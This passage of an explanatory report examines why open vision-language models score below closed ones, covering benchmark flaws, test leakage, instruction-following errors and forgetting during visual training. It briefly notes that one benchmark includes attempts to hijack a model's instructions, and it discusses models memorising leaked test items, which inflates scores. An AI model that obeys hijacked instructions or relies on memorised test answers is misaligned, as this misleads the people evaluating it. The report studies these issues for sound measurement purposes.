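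Multiple-choice tests also hide differences between models, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess. With four options, random guessing shrinks a gap in knowledge by a quarter. In practice, the gap can shrink more. *V-FAT* (2026) tests whether models rely on the picture when the text pulls them toward another answer. With misleading instructions, the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.4 on multiple choice, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 83.1. When the models had to write their own answers, GPT-5.1 scored 78.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 56.0. *DatBench*, from the company DatologyAI (2026), found a similar drop among 27 open models on AI2D, a test about school science diagrams. Their average fell from 77.6 to 40.5 percent when the answer options were removed. That comparison included no closed models.

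### The audit of 23,250 questions

Yuan and colleagues looked for several of these flaws at once. They first gave five models the text of every question without its image. One was the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the other four were small closed models. Each model answered each question eight times, and accuracy averaged 66.7 percent on AI2D and 51.2 percent on MMMU.

The MMMU figure includes lucky guesses. Random guessing scores about 22 percent, so if models guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they would have known about 37 percent of the answers without the images. Yuan and colleagues removed every question with a text-only accuracy above 50 percent, or above 80 percent for yes/no questions, which are easier to guess.

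They then had 12 vision-language models answer the questions with the images included, again eight times each. Average accuracy was above 90 percent on 49.7 percent of the original 23,250 questions. They removed any of these easy questions that the first filter had not already removed.

Many questions have both flaws. About 11,560 were saturated, meaning nearly every model got them right with the image, but the second filter removed only 4,954, so the first must already have removed about 6,600 of them. Roughly 70 percent of the questions removed as answerable from text were therefore also saturated. Such questions raise every model's score but do little to separate open from closed models.

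The last filter targeted questions that seemed hard only because they were faulty. On 695 of the original questions, none of the 12 models was ever marked correct, and human reviewers found that 27.8 percent of those questions were faulty. To find more, Yuan and colleagues used five rules to flag suspicious questions, such as those where most answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key. Five closed models then judged each flagged question twice, the second time after seeing one another's verdicts. If at least three judged it faulty, human experts made the final decision. Some of the faults were in the scoring program, which could not recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form.

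| Filter | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23,250 |
| Answerable from the text | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturated | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Wrong key, ambiguous or hard to score | 1,569 | 7,262 |

Only 15.7 percent of the MMMU questions remained, compared with 96 percent of those from ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. The average score of the 27 models Yuan and colleagues tested fell by 20.3 points.

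The order of the models barely changed. Yuan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Twenty-one of the 27 models moved at most one place in the ranking. The squares of all 27 moves add up to 50, which gives a rank correlation of 0.98.

A high correlation across a wide range of models can still hide changes among models with similar scores. GPT-5 led the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.4 points before filtering but trailed it by 4.3 points afterwards. Asadi and colleagues also found that rankings changed on two of three tests when they removed every question that any of three closed models could answer blind. On both tests, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but the new leads were only one or two points on about 500 questions, which could easily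 be chance.

### Leaked questions

Models learn from huge amounts of web data, which may include test questions and their answers. A model that has memorized them gets a higher score without being more capable. In March 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduced two measures to separate memory from real use of the image:

$$\text{gain} = S_v - S_{wv}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

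A model's gain is its score with images minus its score without them. Its leakage is its score without images minus the score of its language backbone before any visual training. Visual training should not help a model answer questions whose images are missing. If it does, the training data may have contained those questions. The open model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8 on MMMU with images and 43.6 without them, while its backbone, Mixtral, scored 25.7. Its gain was therefore only 1.2 points, and its leakage was 17.9.

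Across seven tests, leakage averaged about 7 points for the 14 open models, 5.3 for GPT-4V and 0.2 for Gemini Pro. Taken at face value, these figures mean that leaks helped the open models more and that the real gap in early 2024 was wider than the measured one.

The measure is unreliable, though, because it also counts points gained by guessing on questions the backbone left unanswered as leakage. The highest figure on MMStar was 17.6 points, for the open model Monkey-Chat. It scored 24.8 without images, close to the 24.6 expected from random guessing, while its backbone scored 7.2. The backbone probably left many questions unanswered, and visual training may only have taught it to always pick a letter. The figure for Sphinx-X-MoE is also uncertain, because the MMMU score of its backbone, Mixtral, rose to 35.1 when the prompt included two solved examples. Using that score would cut the leakage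 from 17.9 to 8.5. For GPT-4V, the calculation uses GPT-4 Turbo as the backbone, although OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4V consists of.

The measure can also miss leakage completely. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar's questions. After three passes, its score with images rose from 37.8 to 50.7, but its score without images fell from 19.4 to 8.7, so its leakage by this measure was zero. The score of another open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, rose from 62 to 99 percent. This was an extreme test, but it shows that leakage could in principle produce a larger lead than most of those between open and closed models.

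Park and colleagues proposed a better check, in which they edit the image so that a different option becomes correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. A model that reads the sign should get the new question right, while one that has memorized the old answer tends to repeat it. The edited questions were easier. The original LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.3 on them, but the model trained on the test scored only 37.0. The check requires only a model's answers, so outsiders could also run it on closed models.

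The evidence conflicts on whether leakage favors open or closed models. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answer options, reasoning that a model that had memorized a question would depend on their original order. They tested nine open and three closed models and concluded that the closed ones were more contaminated. On multiple-choice questions, the evidence for this comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions. GPT-4o lost nothing. On the newer MMStar, no model lost more than 1.2 points.

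### Unequal comparisons

Even a test with perfect questions can give a misleading gap if the open and closed models are not comparable. Yuan and colleagues tested a mix of cheap and flagship closed models on MMGist. The table shows how far the closed models led under five ways of choosing which models to compare.

| Closed models | Open models | Lead on diagrams and reading text | Lead on the average of seven task types |
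|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | All 17 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| All ten | The eight larger ones | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Best from each of five companies | Best larger one from each of five developers | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.3 | 5.8 |

Counting only each developer's best model doubles the gap on diagrams, because the closed models' average rises by almost five points, to 67.3, but the larger open models' average rises by one, to 59.7. The gap more than doubles again when only the best overall open and closed models are compared.

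Group averages show what a typical model can do, but they depend on how many weak models the testers included. Comparing the best models better shows how far open development has come, provided the best open models are included, but MMGist left out the largest open models. On *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of reasoning about videos filmed in conditions such as fog and snow, the much newer Kimi K3 scored 85.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8 percent. That 2.4-point gap may be small partly because both models are close to the top of the scale.

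The measured gap also depends on the reasoning effort setting. When Yuan and colleagues raised it from low to high for five closed models, the models' average score rose by 10.2 points on science and mathematics but only 1.5 points on visual perception. The gain in science and mathematics was nearly as large as the 10.4-point gap there between the average for the closed models and the average for the larger open models. Testing closed models at low effort can therefore hide much of their lead in long calculations, but very little of any lead in perception.

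Limits on answer length penalize models that write long reasoning traces, because a model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit. Yuan and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens, and DatologyAI only 4,096. It is unclear whether these limits hurt open or closed models more. Closed models can reach them too. Asadi and colleagues lowered GPT-5's reasoning effort for questions without images because at high effort it sometimes looped until it ran out of tokens. Cut-off or badly formatted answers may also explain why Qwen3.5-27B scored ten points lower on diagrams in MMGist than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

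A closed model's score can also reflect whatever its owner's service adds. Yuan and colleagues ran the open models on their own chips but had to send questions for the closed models to the owners' services, which could add hidden instructions, resize the image or let the model use tools. Outsiders usually cannot tell. Instructions alone can change a model's behavior a great deal. When prompts included instructions common in such tests, most models that Asadi and colleagues tested became more likely to describe images they had not been given. Hidden additions would presumably favor closed models, since their owners have no reason to keep ones that lower scores, but the size of the effect is unknown.

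### How far flaws can explain the gap

Comparing scores before and after the MMGist filters shows how the flawed questions affected the gap. These figures weight each of the 18 source tests equally, so they differ slightly from the averages over seven task types.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ten closed models, average | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| Eight larger open models, average | 63.0 | 42.2 |
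| Difference | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6 | 54.1 |
| Difference | 7.7 | 11.1 |

The gap grew when flawed questions were removed, mostly because the filters removed easy questions on which open and closed models had similar scores. If flawed questions had created the gap, it should have shrunk. The relative difference in errors changed little, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B making 1.34 times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro before filtering and 1.32 times as many afterwards.

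The filters could have introduced their own bias. Four of the five models that answered without images were closed, so the first filter probably removed more questions that closed models found easy, which should have reduced their lead. The last filter may have increased it, because all five judges were closed models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and may have been too quick to reject answer keys they disagreed with. Human experts reviewed those rejections, which limits this bias but may not remove it.

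Flawed questions can easily account for a lead of one or two points, so the order of close rivals such as GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is uncertain. They can explain much less of the largest gaps. If the answer key is wrong for 6 percent of a test's questions, for example, those errors can create a lead of at most 6 points. Wrong keys and questions that can be answered without the image cannot explain much of the 18-point lead on the primary-school puzzles from Zambia and India, because adults agreed on 94 percent of the answers and the puzzles contain very little text. Leakage is harder to rule out, because nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini's training data included those exams.

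## Do open models fail because they do not follow instructions?

Poor instruction following explains part of the gap, mostly in 2023. Several early open models lost points because they gave answers that a scoring program could not read, or one-word answers when the user wanted an explanation. These failures could ruin a score on a simple yes/no test, but they mattered much less on the reasoning tests where GPT-4V had its largest leads. Small open models still fail to follow detailed instructions fairly often in 2026, but most reasoning tests require only a letter, a number or a short answer.

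### Wrong form or wrong task

Poor instruction following can mean answering in the wrong format or misunderstanding the task. A model that answers the museum question with "2021, when attendance doubled" instead of a letter has solved the problem but used the wrong format. A more tolerant scoring program would accept that answer, so the model's score makes it look weaker than it is. A model that describes the chart, or names the year with the most visitors, has a real weakness because it has not done the task, and it would get no credit even under more tolerant scoring.

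The yes/no test *MME* lists four common problems that lowered scores in 2023. The first is not following instructions, and the others are poor perception, poor reasoning and a tendency to agree that an object is in the picture when it is not. Every question ends with a request to answer yes or no, but some models replied with a statement, which is marked wrong unless "yes" or "no" appears at the beginning. The researchers had also tried multiple-choice questions, but concluded they might be too complex for the models of the time to follow.

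*MME* does not count how often each problem occurred, but its pairs of yes and no questions give some clues, because different kinds of failure produce different score patterns.

| What the model does | Questions right | Images with both questions right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | About 50% | About 25% | – |
| Gives the same answer to both questions | 50% | 0% | PandaGPT on counting |
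| Never begins with "yes" or "no" | 0% | 0% | MiniGPT-4 on translation |

MiniGPT-4 got all 40 yes-or-no translation questions wrong. Guessing would have gotten about 20 right, so poor Chinese cannot explain the score. MiniGPT-4 most likely failed because its replies did not begin with "yes" or "no". It also got 36 percent of 294 questions about film posters right, while guessing would almost never score below 40 percent on that many questions. PandaGPT, another open model, did answer every counting question in the required form, but its answer did not depend on which of the two questions it received.

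### How often a program could read the answers

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) measured formatting errors directly, using about 3,000 multiple-choice questions on perception and reasoning. A simple program first looks for the chosen option in a model's reply. If it finds none, GPT-4 reads the question, the options and the reply, and picks the option that matches. On a sample of about 420 replies that the program could not match to an option, GPT-4 agreed with human volunteers 91.5 percent of the time.

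The table gives results from the benchmark's 2024 revision. The last column shows accuracy when each model answers every question once and GPT-4 helps read the replies.

| Model | Replies the program could read | Points gained with GPT-4's help | Accuracy with GPT-4's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 85.7% | 8.8 | 56.8 |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 93.6% | 4.3 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Over 99% | Under 1 | 75.8 |
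| GPT-4V (closed) | 91.8% | 3.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus (closed) | 77.4% | 15.0 | 79.5 |

All the closed models that Liu and colleagues tested also often failed to answer in the required form, and Qwen-VL-Plus did so more often than the open model MiniGPT-4. Some of GPT-4V's unreadable replies were refusals. It declined to answer 1.8 percent of the time, mostly when asked to identify a celebrity.

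These figures allow an estimate of how much errors of form added to the gap. With GPT-4's help, MiniGPT-4 trailed GPT-4V by 28.3 points. Without it, both models would have scored lower and the gap would have been 33.5 points, about a sixth of it due to errors of form. For InstructBLIP, such errors would have added less than a point to a gap of about 24. For LLaVA-1.5, the gap would have shrunk from about 9 points to about 6 without GPT-4's help, because GPT-4V missed the required form more often than LLaVA-1.5 did. These estimates are approximate because the accuracy figures cover only the public part of the test, while the gains cover all of it.

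Following the required format is also weak evidence of a model's ability. The program could read over 99 percent of the replies from OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, but only 36.7 percent of the model's answers were correct. Liu and colleagues then asked each question several times, moving the options to different letters, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. OpenFlamingo's score fell to 2.6 percent, so it was mostly choosing letters regardless of the options they stood for. GPT-4V's score fell much less, from 85.1 to 74.3 percent.

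### Why InstructBLIP answered too briefly

The LLaVA-1.5 paper gives two reasons why InstructBLIP answered just "yes" when asked for a detailed explanation. The first is that some of InstructBLIP's training examples had the form "Q: question A: answer", which does not show whether the user wants a word or a paragraph. A model trained on many short answers in this form can learn to answer everything briefly.

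The other reason is that instruction tuning changed only the Q-Former, so its output had to convey both the image's content and the desired length of the reply to the frozen backbone. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Q-Former was too small to do this well. Their experiments modified LLaVA rather than InstructBLIP, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

They fixed this by adding one line to questions that needed short answers: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." They first tried it on a LLaVA model that had been trained on captions but had not yet had visual instruction tuning. Given a question about the color of a man's shirt, the model output a full sentence saying he was wearing a yellow shirt, and the "Q: A:" format produced the same sentence. With the extra line, the output was "Yellow." The backbone had been frozen until then, so it must have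 learned to follow the instruction during its earlier training on text.

Liu and colleagues then used the line in training and measured its effect separately from the effect of adding VQA-v2, a large set of short-answer questions about photographs.

| Model | MME perception (maximum 2,000) | MM-Vet (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (7B) | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA with VQA-v2 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA with VQA-v2 and the format line | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |
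| InstructBLIP (14B), for comparison | 1,212.8 | 25.6 |

Random guessing scores about 750 points on MME's perception tasks, and the original LLaVA scored barely above that. Liu and colleagues say it tended to answer yes to yes/no questions because its training data had too few of them. Adding VQA-v2 and the format line raised LLaVA's score by 514 points without a better encoder or a larger backbone. That brought it within 90 points of GPT-4V, though GPT-4V had lost up to 200 points by refusing to identify celebrities. The format line alone accounts for about a quarter of the rise. VQA-v2 contributed the rest, but it trained the model to interpret images as well as to answer briefly.

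The same changes raised LLaVA's score on the open-ended questions of MM-Vet by less than a point, leaving it over 40 points below GPT-4V's. Learning the right form of answer can thus close most of a gap on simple yes/no questions but almost none of it on harder questions where a grader reads the full answer.

LLaVA-1.5's training also included multiple-choice questions with a line asking for the option's letter. This probably explains why MMBench's program could read nearly all the model's replies.

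### Many forms of answer

*MEGA-BENCH* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, October 2024) tested models on 505 tasks with much more varied answers, including numbers, code, coordinates and structured data. The prompt describes the required answer format and shows one solved example. The scoring program accepts answers with small slips, such as the wrong kind of quotation mark. If it still can't find an answer, it records a failure to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from four other kinds of error: perception, missing knowledge, missing capability (mainly in reasoning) and refusal.

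They report that failure to follow instructions is much more common in open models, but give no figures for this comparison. They counted the types of error only for GPT-4o, on 255 tasks, where reasoning errors were the most common. Their category also combines the two failures described above, since it includes both answers in the wrong format and irrelevant replies from models that misunderstood the task.

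Comparing scores across answer types gives a rough check. If open models trailed mainly because they didn't follow format instructions, GPT-4o's lead should be largest on questions with the strictest format rules and smallest on questions that accept any wording. The table shows its lead, in points, over three large open models.

| Type of answer | Lead over Qwen2-VL-72B | Lead over InternVL2-76B | Lead over LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
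|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.5 | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| Structured data | 3.0 | 13.2 | 22.1 |
| Numbers | 4.3 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Exact text | 8.9 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| Contextual formatted text | 9.2 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Open-ended | 11.1 | 16.9 | 19.8 |

Qwen2-VL-72B, the best open model in the comparison, shows the opposite pattern, trailing by only 3 points on structured data but by 11 on open-ended answers. The 11-point gap could be too large, because a version of GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers and may have scored answers in its own style higher. A program checked the structured data against fixed rules, so this bias could not affect the 3-point gap.

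LLaVA-OneVision-72B fits the format explanation better, since it trailed by 22 points on structured data and by 15 on multiple choice. But it also did very badly on documents and screenshots, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it reads text poorly. A model that can't read an invoice will fail to copy its contents into a table, even if it follows instructions well.

Chen and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering. This lowered the scores of 10 of the 13 open models, though by less than three points each. Some models wrote out their reasoning and then failed to follow the required format. Llama-3.2-11B improved from 10 to 16 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fuller description of the format in the step-by-step prompt. It still scored far below GPT-4o mini, a small closed model that got 41.

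### Training without format instructions

A language model that follows instructions well can become worse at it after visual instruction tuning. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether this decline is caused by the images or by how the training examples are written. They used LLaVA-1.5's design with two backbones, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and kept the encoder and connector design the same. They trained versions of each backbone on five sets of examples.

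| Training set | Number of examples | Material | States the form of answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct-150K | About 150,000 | Images | No |
| FOVIT | 5,000 | Images | Yes |
| NoFOVIT | 5,000 | Images | No |
| FOIT | 5,000 | Captions only | Yes |
| NoFOIT | 5,000 | Captions only | No |

GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA-Instruct-150K data for the original LLaVA. To make the four smaller sets, Shiono and colleagues took 5,000 photographs and had GPT-4V caption them. They then used 100 instructions about form, such as writing only in lowercase. GPT-4 wrote a question, an answer that followed the instruction, and a second answer written without regard to it. The researchers checked 100 of the examples with instructions and found that 95 matched the image and 83 followed the instruction.

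The tests contain only text. They come from nine datasets that ask a model to sort sentences into two classes, for example positive and negative film reviews. Each dataset appears with three sets of labels:

- **Natural:** the model must answer "positive" for a positive review and "negative" for a negative one.
- **Neutral:** it must answer "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one.
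- **Unnatural:** it must answer "negative" for a positive review and "positive" for a negative one.

The unnatural labels show whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with what it has learned. A model that classifies the review correctly but does not follow the instruction will give the wrong label.

Shiono and colleagues scored the replies with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reply's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply:

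$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "positive" and the model replies "the movie review is positive". The program ignores "the", which leaves four words, one of them correct. Precision is therefore 1/4 and recall is 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

A reply that contains the right label can still score less than half credit if it includes other words. For a correct one-word label in a reply of n counted words, F1 is 2/(n + 1), so longer replies score lower. In one published example, the model trained on LLaVA-Instruct-150K replied "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which has six counted words and an F1 of about 0.29. Llama 2 without visual training gave only the label and received full credit.

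F1 fell after training for every model except the Llama 2 model trained on captions with format instructions. Models trained with format instructions did better than those trained without them, whether they learned from images or only from captions. Since training on text alone could also lower F1, this suggests that the lack of format instructions caused much of the decline.

Adding the 5,000 FOVIT examples to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, about 3 percent of the resulting mixture, raised F1 for both backbones. General visual ability did not decline much. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about varied images, the Llama 2 model's score fell from 50.4 to 49.4 and the Llama 3.1 model's rose from 45.4 to 49.0.

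Recall helps to separate errors of form from misunderstood tasks, because extra words do not lower it.

| Backbone | Recall with LLaVA-Instruct-150K | Recall with FOVIT added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 49.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.9 | 67.4 |

For Llama 3.1, F1 rose while recall hardly changed, so the added examples mainly taught the model to leave out unnecessary words. For Llama 2, recall rose by ten points, so the model also gave the correct label more often. Shiono and colleagues describe recall before the remedy as high, meaning that the models usually included the right label but didn't give it alone. That is doubtful for Llama 2, because choosing one of the two labels at random would give a recall of about 50. Many of its replies must have contained the wrong label or none at all.

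The experiment shows that visual instruction tuning can weaken instruction following and that the damage is easy to repair. It does not show how much this weakening contributes to the gap between open and closed models, because it compares no closed models and its tests of instruction following contain no images. It also applies better to the original LLaVA than to its successors. LLaVA-1.5's training data included instructions about answer format, which Shiono and colleagues left out by using only LLaVA-Instruct-150K. Whether visual training also damages a backbone's knowledge and reasoning is a separate question.

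### Instruction following in 2026

Newer tests give models several requirements at once. MM-IFEval (2025) has requirements about the reply, such as its length or style, and others that depend on what the image shows. In *VISA* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 63.9 percent on requirements about the reply and 60.0 percent on those that depend on the image, for an average of 63.0. It answered without a reasoning trace, so it might score higher if it reasoned first.

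*VISA* also gives scores for a model with 4 billion parameters after extra training on instruction following. With one set of training examples, it scored 65.7 percent on requirements about the reply, slightly above the larger Qwen3.5-9B, but 46.0 percent on requirements tied to the image, 14 points below Qwen3.5-9B. Such training may therefore improve the form of a reply more than a model's ability to check the reply against the image.

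Scores are higher on *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which has questions in Chinese and English and includes attempts to hijack the model's instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, another small open model, averaged 78.7 percent. Training on the benchmark's examples raised scores to around 90 percent, and the improvement carried over to MM-IFEval and to MIA, another test of instruction following with images. The model kept its ability to answer questions about images and to read text in them. As in Shiono and colleagues' experiment, suitable training data could fix much of the problem.

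According to *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026), models can often satisfy MM-IFEval's instructions without looking at the image, so a high score on such a test does not always mean that a model used it. The grader, which is itself a model, may also accept a reply that obeys the wording of the request but contradicts the image. MM-IFEval may therefore miss some cases in which a model misunderstood the task.

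These scores show that small open models have room to improve, but they do not establish how far open models trail closed ones in following instructions. Measuring that gap would require scores for the strongest open and closed models on the same questions, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B are far from the largest open models.

### How much of the gap this explains

In January 2024, GPT-4V's lead over the best open model was about twice as large on the open-ended InfiMM-Eval as on MMMU, where most questions are multiple choice. If format errors had caused most of the early gap, the lead should have been smallest on tests that accept an answer in any words. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that format errors were not the main cause.

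Changing the wording of the instructions did not remove the gap either. *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 models on tasks that combine text and images, such as detecting sarcasm in a captioned picture. Because a single wording might favor some models, it tried ten versions of the instructions and recorded each model's best result. The best version varied by model, though a question-and-answer format generally worked best. The closed models GPT-4V and GLM-4V-Plus still led on most tasks, with especially large leads on problems that took several steps.

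In 2023, answering in the wrong format explained much of the poor performance of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on yes/no questions, and perhaps a sixth of MiniGPT-4's gap on a multiple-choice test such as MMBench. It explained very little of LLaVA-1.5's gap, since LLaVA-1.5 followed the required format more reliably than GPT-4V. Misunderstanding the task may also have contributed to the gaps, but no test from that period measured this separately.

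Formatting errors probably explain even less of today's gap. If 2 percent of a model's replies are unreadable, it loses at most 2 points. Testers now often have a language model read any answer that the scoring program misses, as *PEAR* did for a small share of responses in October 2026. When Yuan and colleagues filtered 18 tests to remove questions that were faulty, hard to score, too easy or answerable without the image, the closed models' lead grew.

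Misunderstood instructions are harder to rule out, because a wrong answer letter looks the same whether the model misread the question or reasoned badly. Misunderstanding probably does not explain most of the gap on visual puzzles such as those from Zambia and India, where the instruction is often just to find the shape that does not belong. It could matter more on tasks with long instructions, such as estimating a protein's weight from a photograph of a gel, which takes several steps in the right order.

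## Does training on images weaken the language model inside?

Training on images often weakens the text abilities of the backbone language model, but the losses are small in the newest open models that researchers have measured. In 2024, a backbone could lose ten points on a test of general knowledge. By September 2026, models mostly kept their knowledge, and the clearest losses were in step-by-step mathematics and in following rules about answer format. These losses therefore probably explain little of the current gap between open and closed models, although outsiders cannot check whether closed models lose less.

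### How forgetting happens

A backbone has one set of weights for everything it does. Visual instruction tuning changes these weights to make the right answers to image questions more probable, and nothing in that goal protects what the weights did before. If η is the size of one small training step, the step changes the model's loss on text (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{text}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{text}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{image}}$$

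The gradient of a loss, ∇L, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. When the gradients of the image and text losses point in similar directions, learning from images also improves the model's text predictions, but when they conflict, those predictions get worse. Narrow image data probably makes conflict more likely. For instance, a model that learns from hundreds of thousands of one-word answers about photographs gets little practice writing out a calculation.

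The direction in which the weights move matters more than the distance. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how far the weights of Qwen2.5-VL's backbone are from those of the text-only Qwen2.5, then moved the text-only model's weights equally far in random directions. Its score on a test of instruction following fell by 61 points, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's backbone scores only about 10 points below the original text-only model.

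Damage can also build up over several rounds of training. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and Vanschoren (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images. One round did not measurably harm abilities outside the training. After three successive rounds, the model's perplexity on general text, another measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10 to 100 times its original level. Janus-Pro could already handle images before the experiment, so this is a warning about later fine-tuning.

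### Early clues from MMMU and InfiMM-Eval

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues noted that many open vision-language models scored lower on MMMU than language models that had no access to the images and worked from LLaVA's captions and text extracted by character-recognition software. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which keep the language model frozen during training, also did well for their time. Wang and colleagues inferred that MMMU requires knowledge from the language model's original training, and that most other open models may have lost some of it.

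Both clues are weak. A language model given captions could score higher simply because it is better than the backbones inside the vision-language models, and many MMMU questions don't require the image. As for freezing, LLaVA-1.5's whole backbone was trained, yet it scored slightly higher than BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. MiniGPT-4 had a frozen backbone and the lowest score in the survey.

On InfiMM-Eval, the models with frozen backbones did much worse.

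| Model | Backbone in visual training | MMMU | InfiMM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Frozen | 35.4 | 19.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Frozen | 35.7 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Trained | 36.4 | 32.6 |
| CogVLM-Chat | Trained | 32.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Trained | 35.9 | 37.4 |

SPHINX-v2 scored even higher on InfiMM-Eval, and its backbone had also been trained. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the backbone at some stage, while carefully controlling the learning rate and number of steps to limit forgetting. In their comparison, Qwen-VL's InfiMM-Eval score rose from 21.3 before instruction tuning to 33.4 after it.

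These results are compatible because the two tests measure different abilities. MMMU depends heavily on college-level knowledge, which training the backbone on images can erode. InfiMM-Eval requires less specialist knowledge, but a model must explain in its own words what follows from a picture, and a frozen backbone cannot adapt to that task. Training the backbone could therefore raise a model's InfiMM-Eval score while lowering its MMMU score. The models also differ in backbone, encoder and data, so measuring forgetting requires testing the same backbone before and after visual training.

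### The same backbone before and after

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on 16 text tests in *Wings*. They gave two backbones, Vicuna and the stronger Qwen1.5-7B, the same visual training on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data. They also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, and their own design, WINGS.

The table shows three of the text tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), RACE-High (reading comprehension) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The last row gives scores on MMMU's validation questions, which include images.

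| Test | Vicuna | Vicuna, visually trained | Qwen1.5 | Qwen1.5, visually trained | Qwen1.5 with LoRA | WINGS (Qwen1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.2 | 51.1 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| RACE-High | 58.7 | 53.2 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.2 | 23.7 | 56.8 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 52.1 |
| MMMU | – | 35.7 | – | 34.6 | 32.3 | 39.9 |

After visual training, Qwen1.5 lost an average of 3.6 points across the 16 tests, while Vicuna lost only 0.7. The visually trained Vicuna is essentially LLaVA-1.5, so forgetting cannot explain much of LLaVA-1.5's weakness. Visual training erased Qwen1.5's ten-point lead over Vicuna on MMLU, and the resulting vision-language model did no better than Vicuna's on MMMU. However, both language models improved on SIQA, a test of social common sense.

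WINGS kept nearly all of Qwen1.5's score on the text benchmark MMLU and scored about five points higher than ordinary training on the multimodal benchmark MMMU. This suggests that forgetting can harm reasoning about images as well as text, but WINGS also adds new components that could have raised the MMMU score by themselves. LoRA kept nearly as much of the MMLU score but scored lower than ordinary training on MMMU, so preserving the backbone is not enough to improve reasoning about images.

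Zhang and colleagues link forgetting to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. For each layer of the backbone, they measured how much attention went to the text before an image and to the text after it. They calculated the correlation ρ between the two series across layers and defined the attention shift as 1 − ρ, averaged over inputs. Among more than 100 models they trained, those with a larger shift tended to do worse on text. The correlation does not show that the shift causes the decline, but it motivated the design of WINGS, which adds one small module for images and one for text beside the attention in each layer. Another small network sets the weight of each module's output.

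### Newer open models

Choi and colleagues extracted the language models from six released vision-language models and compared each with a text-only model from the same family. The table shows the change in points on four text tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Text-only reference | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
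|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | +3.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | +1.6 | −3.4 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2 | −2.3 | −3.2 | −11.9 | −8.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | +3.0 | −0.2 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | −2.1 | −7.4 | −14.3 | −9.8 |
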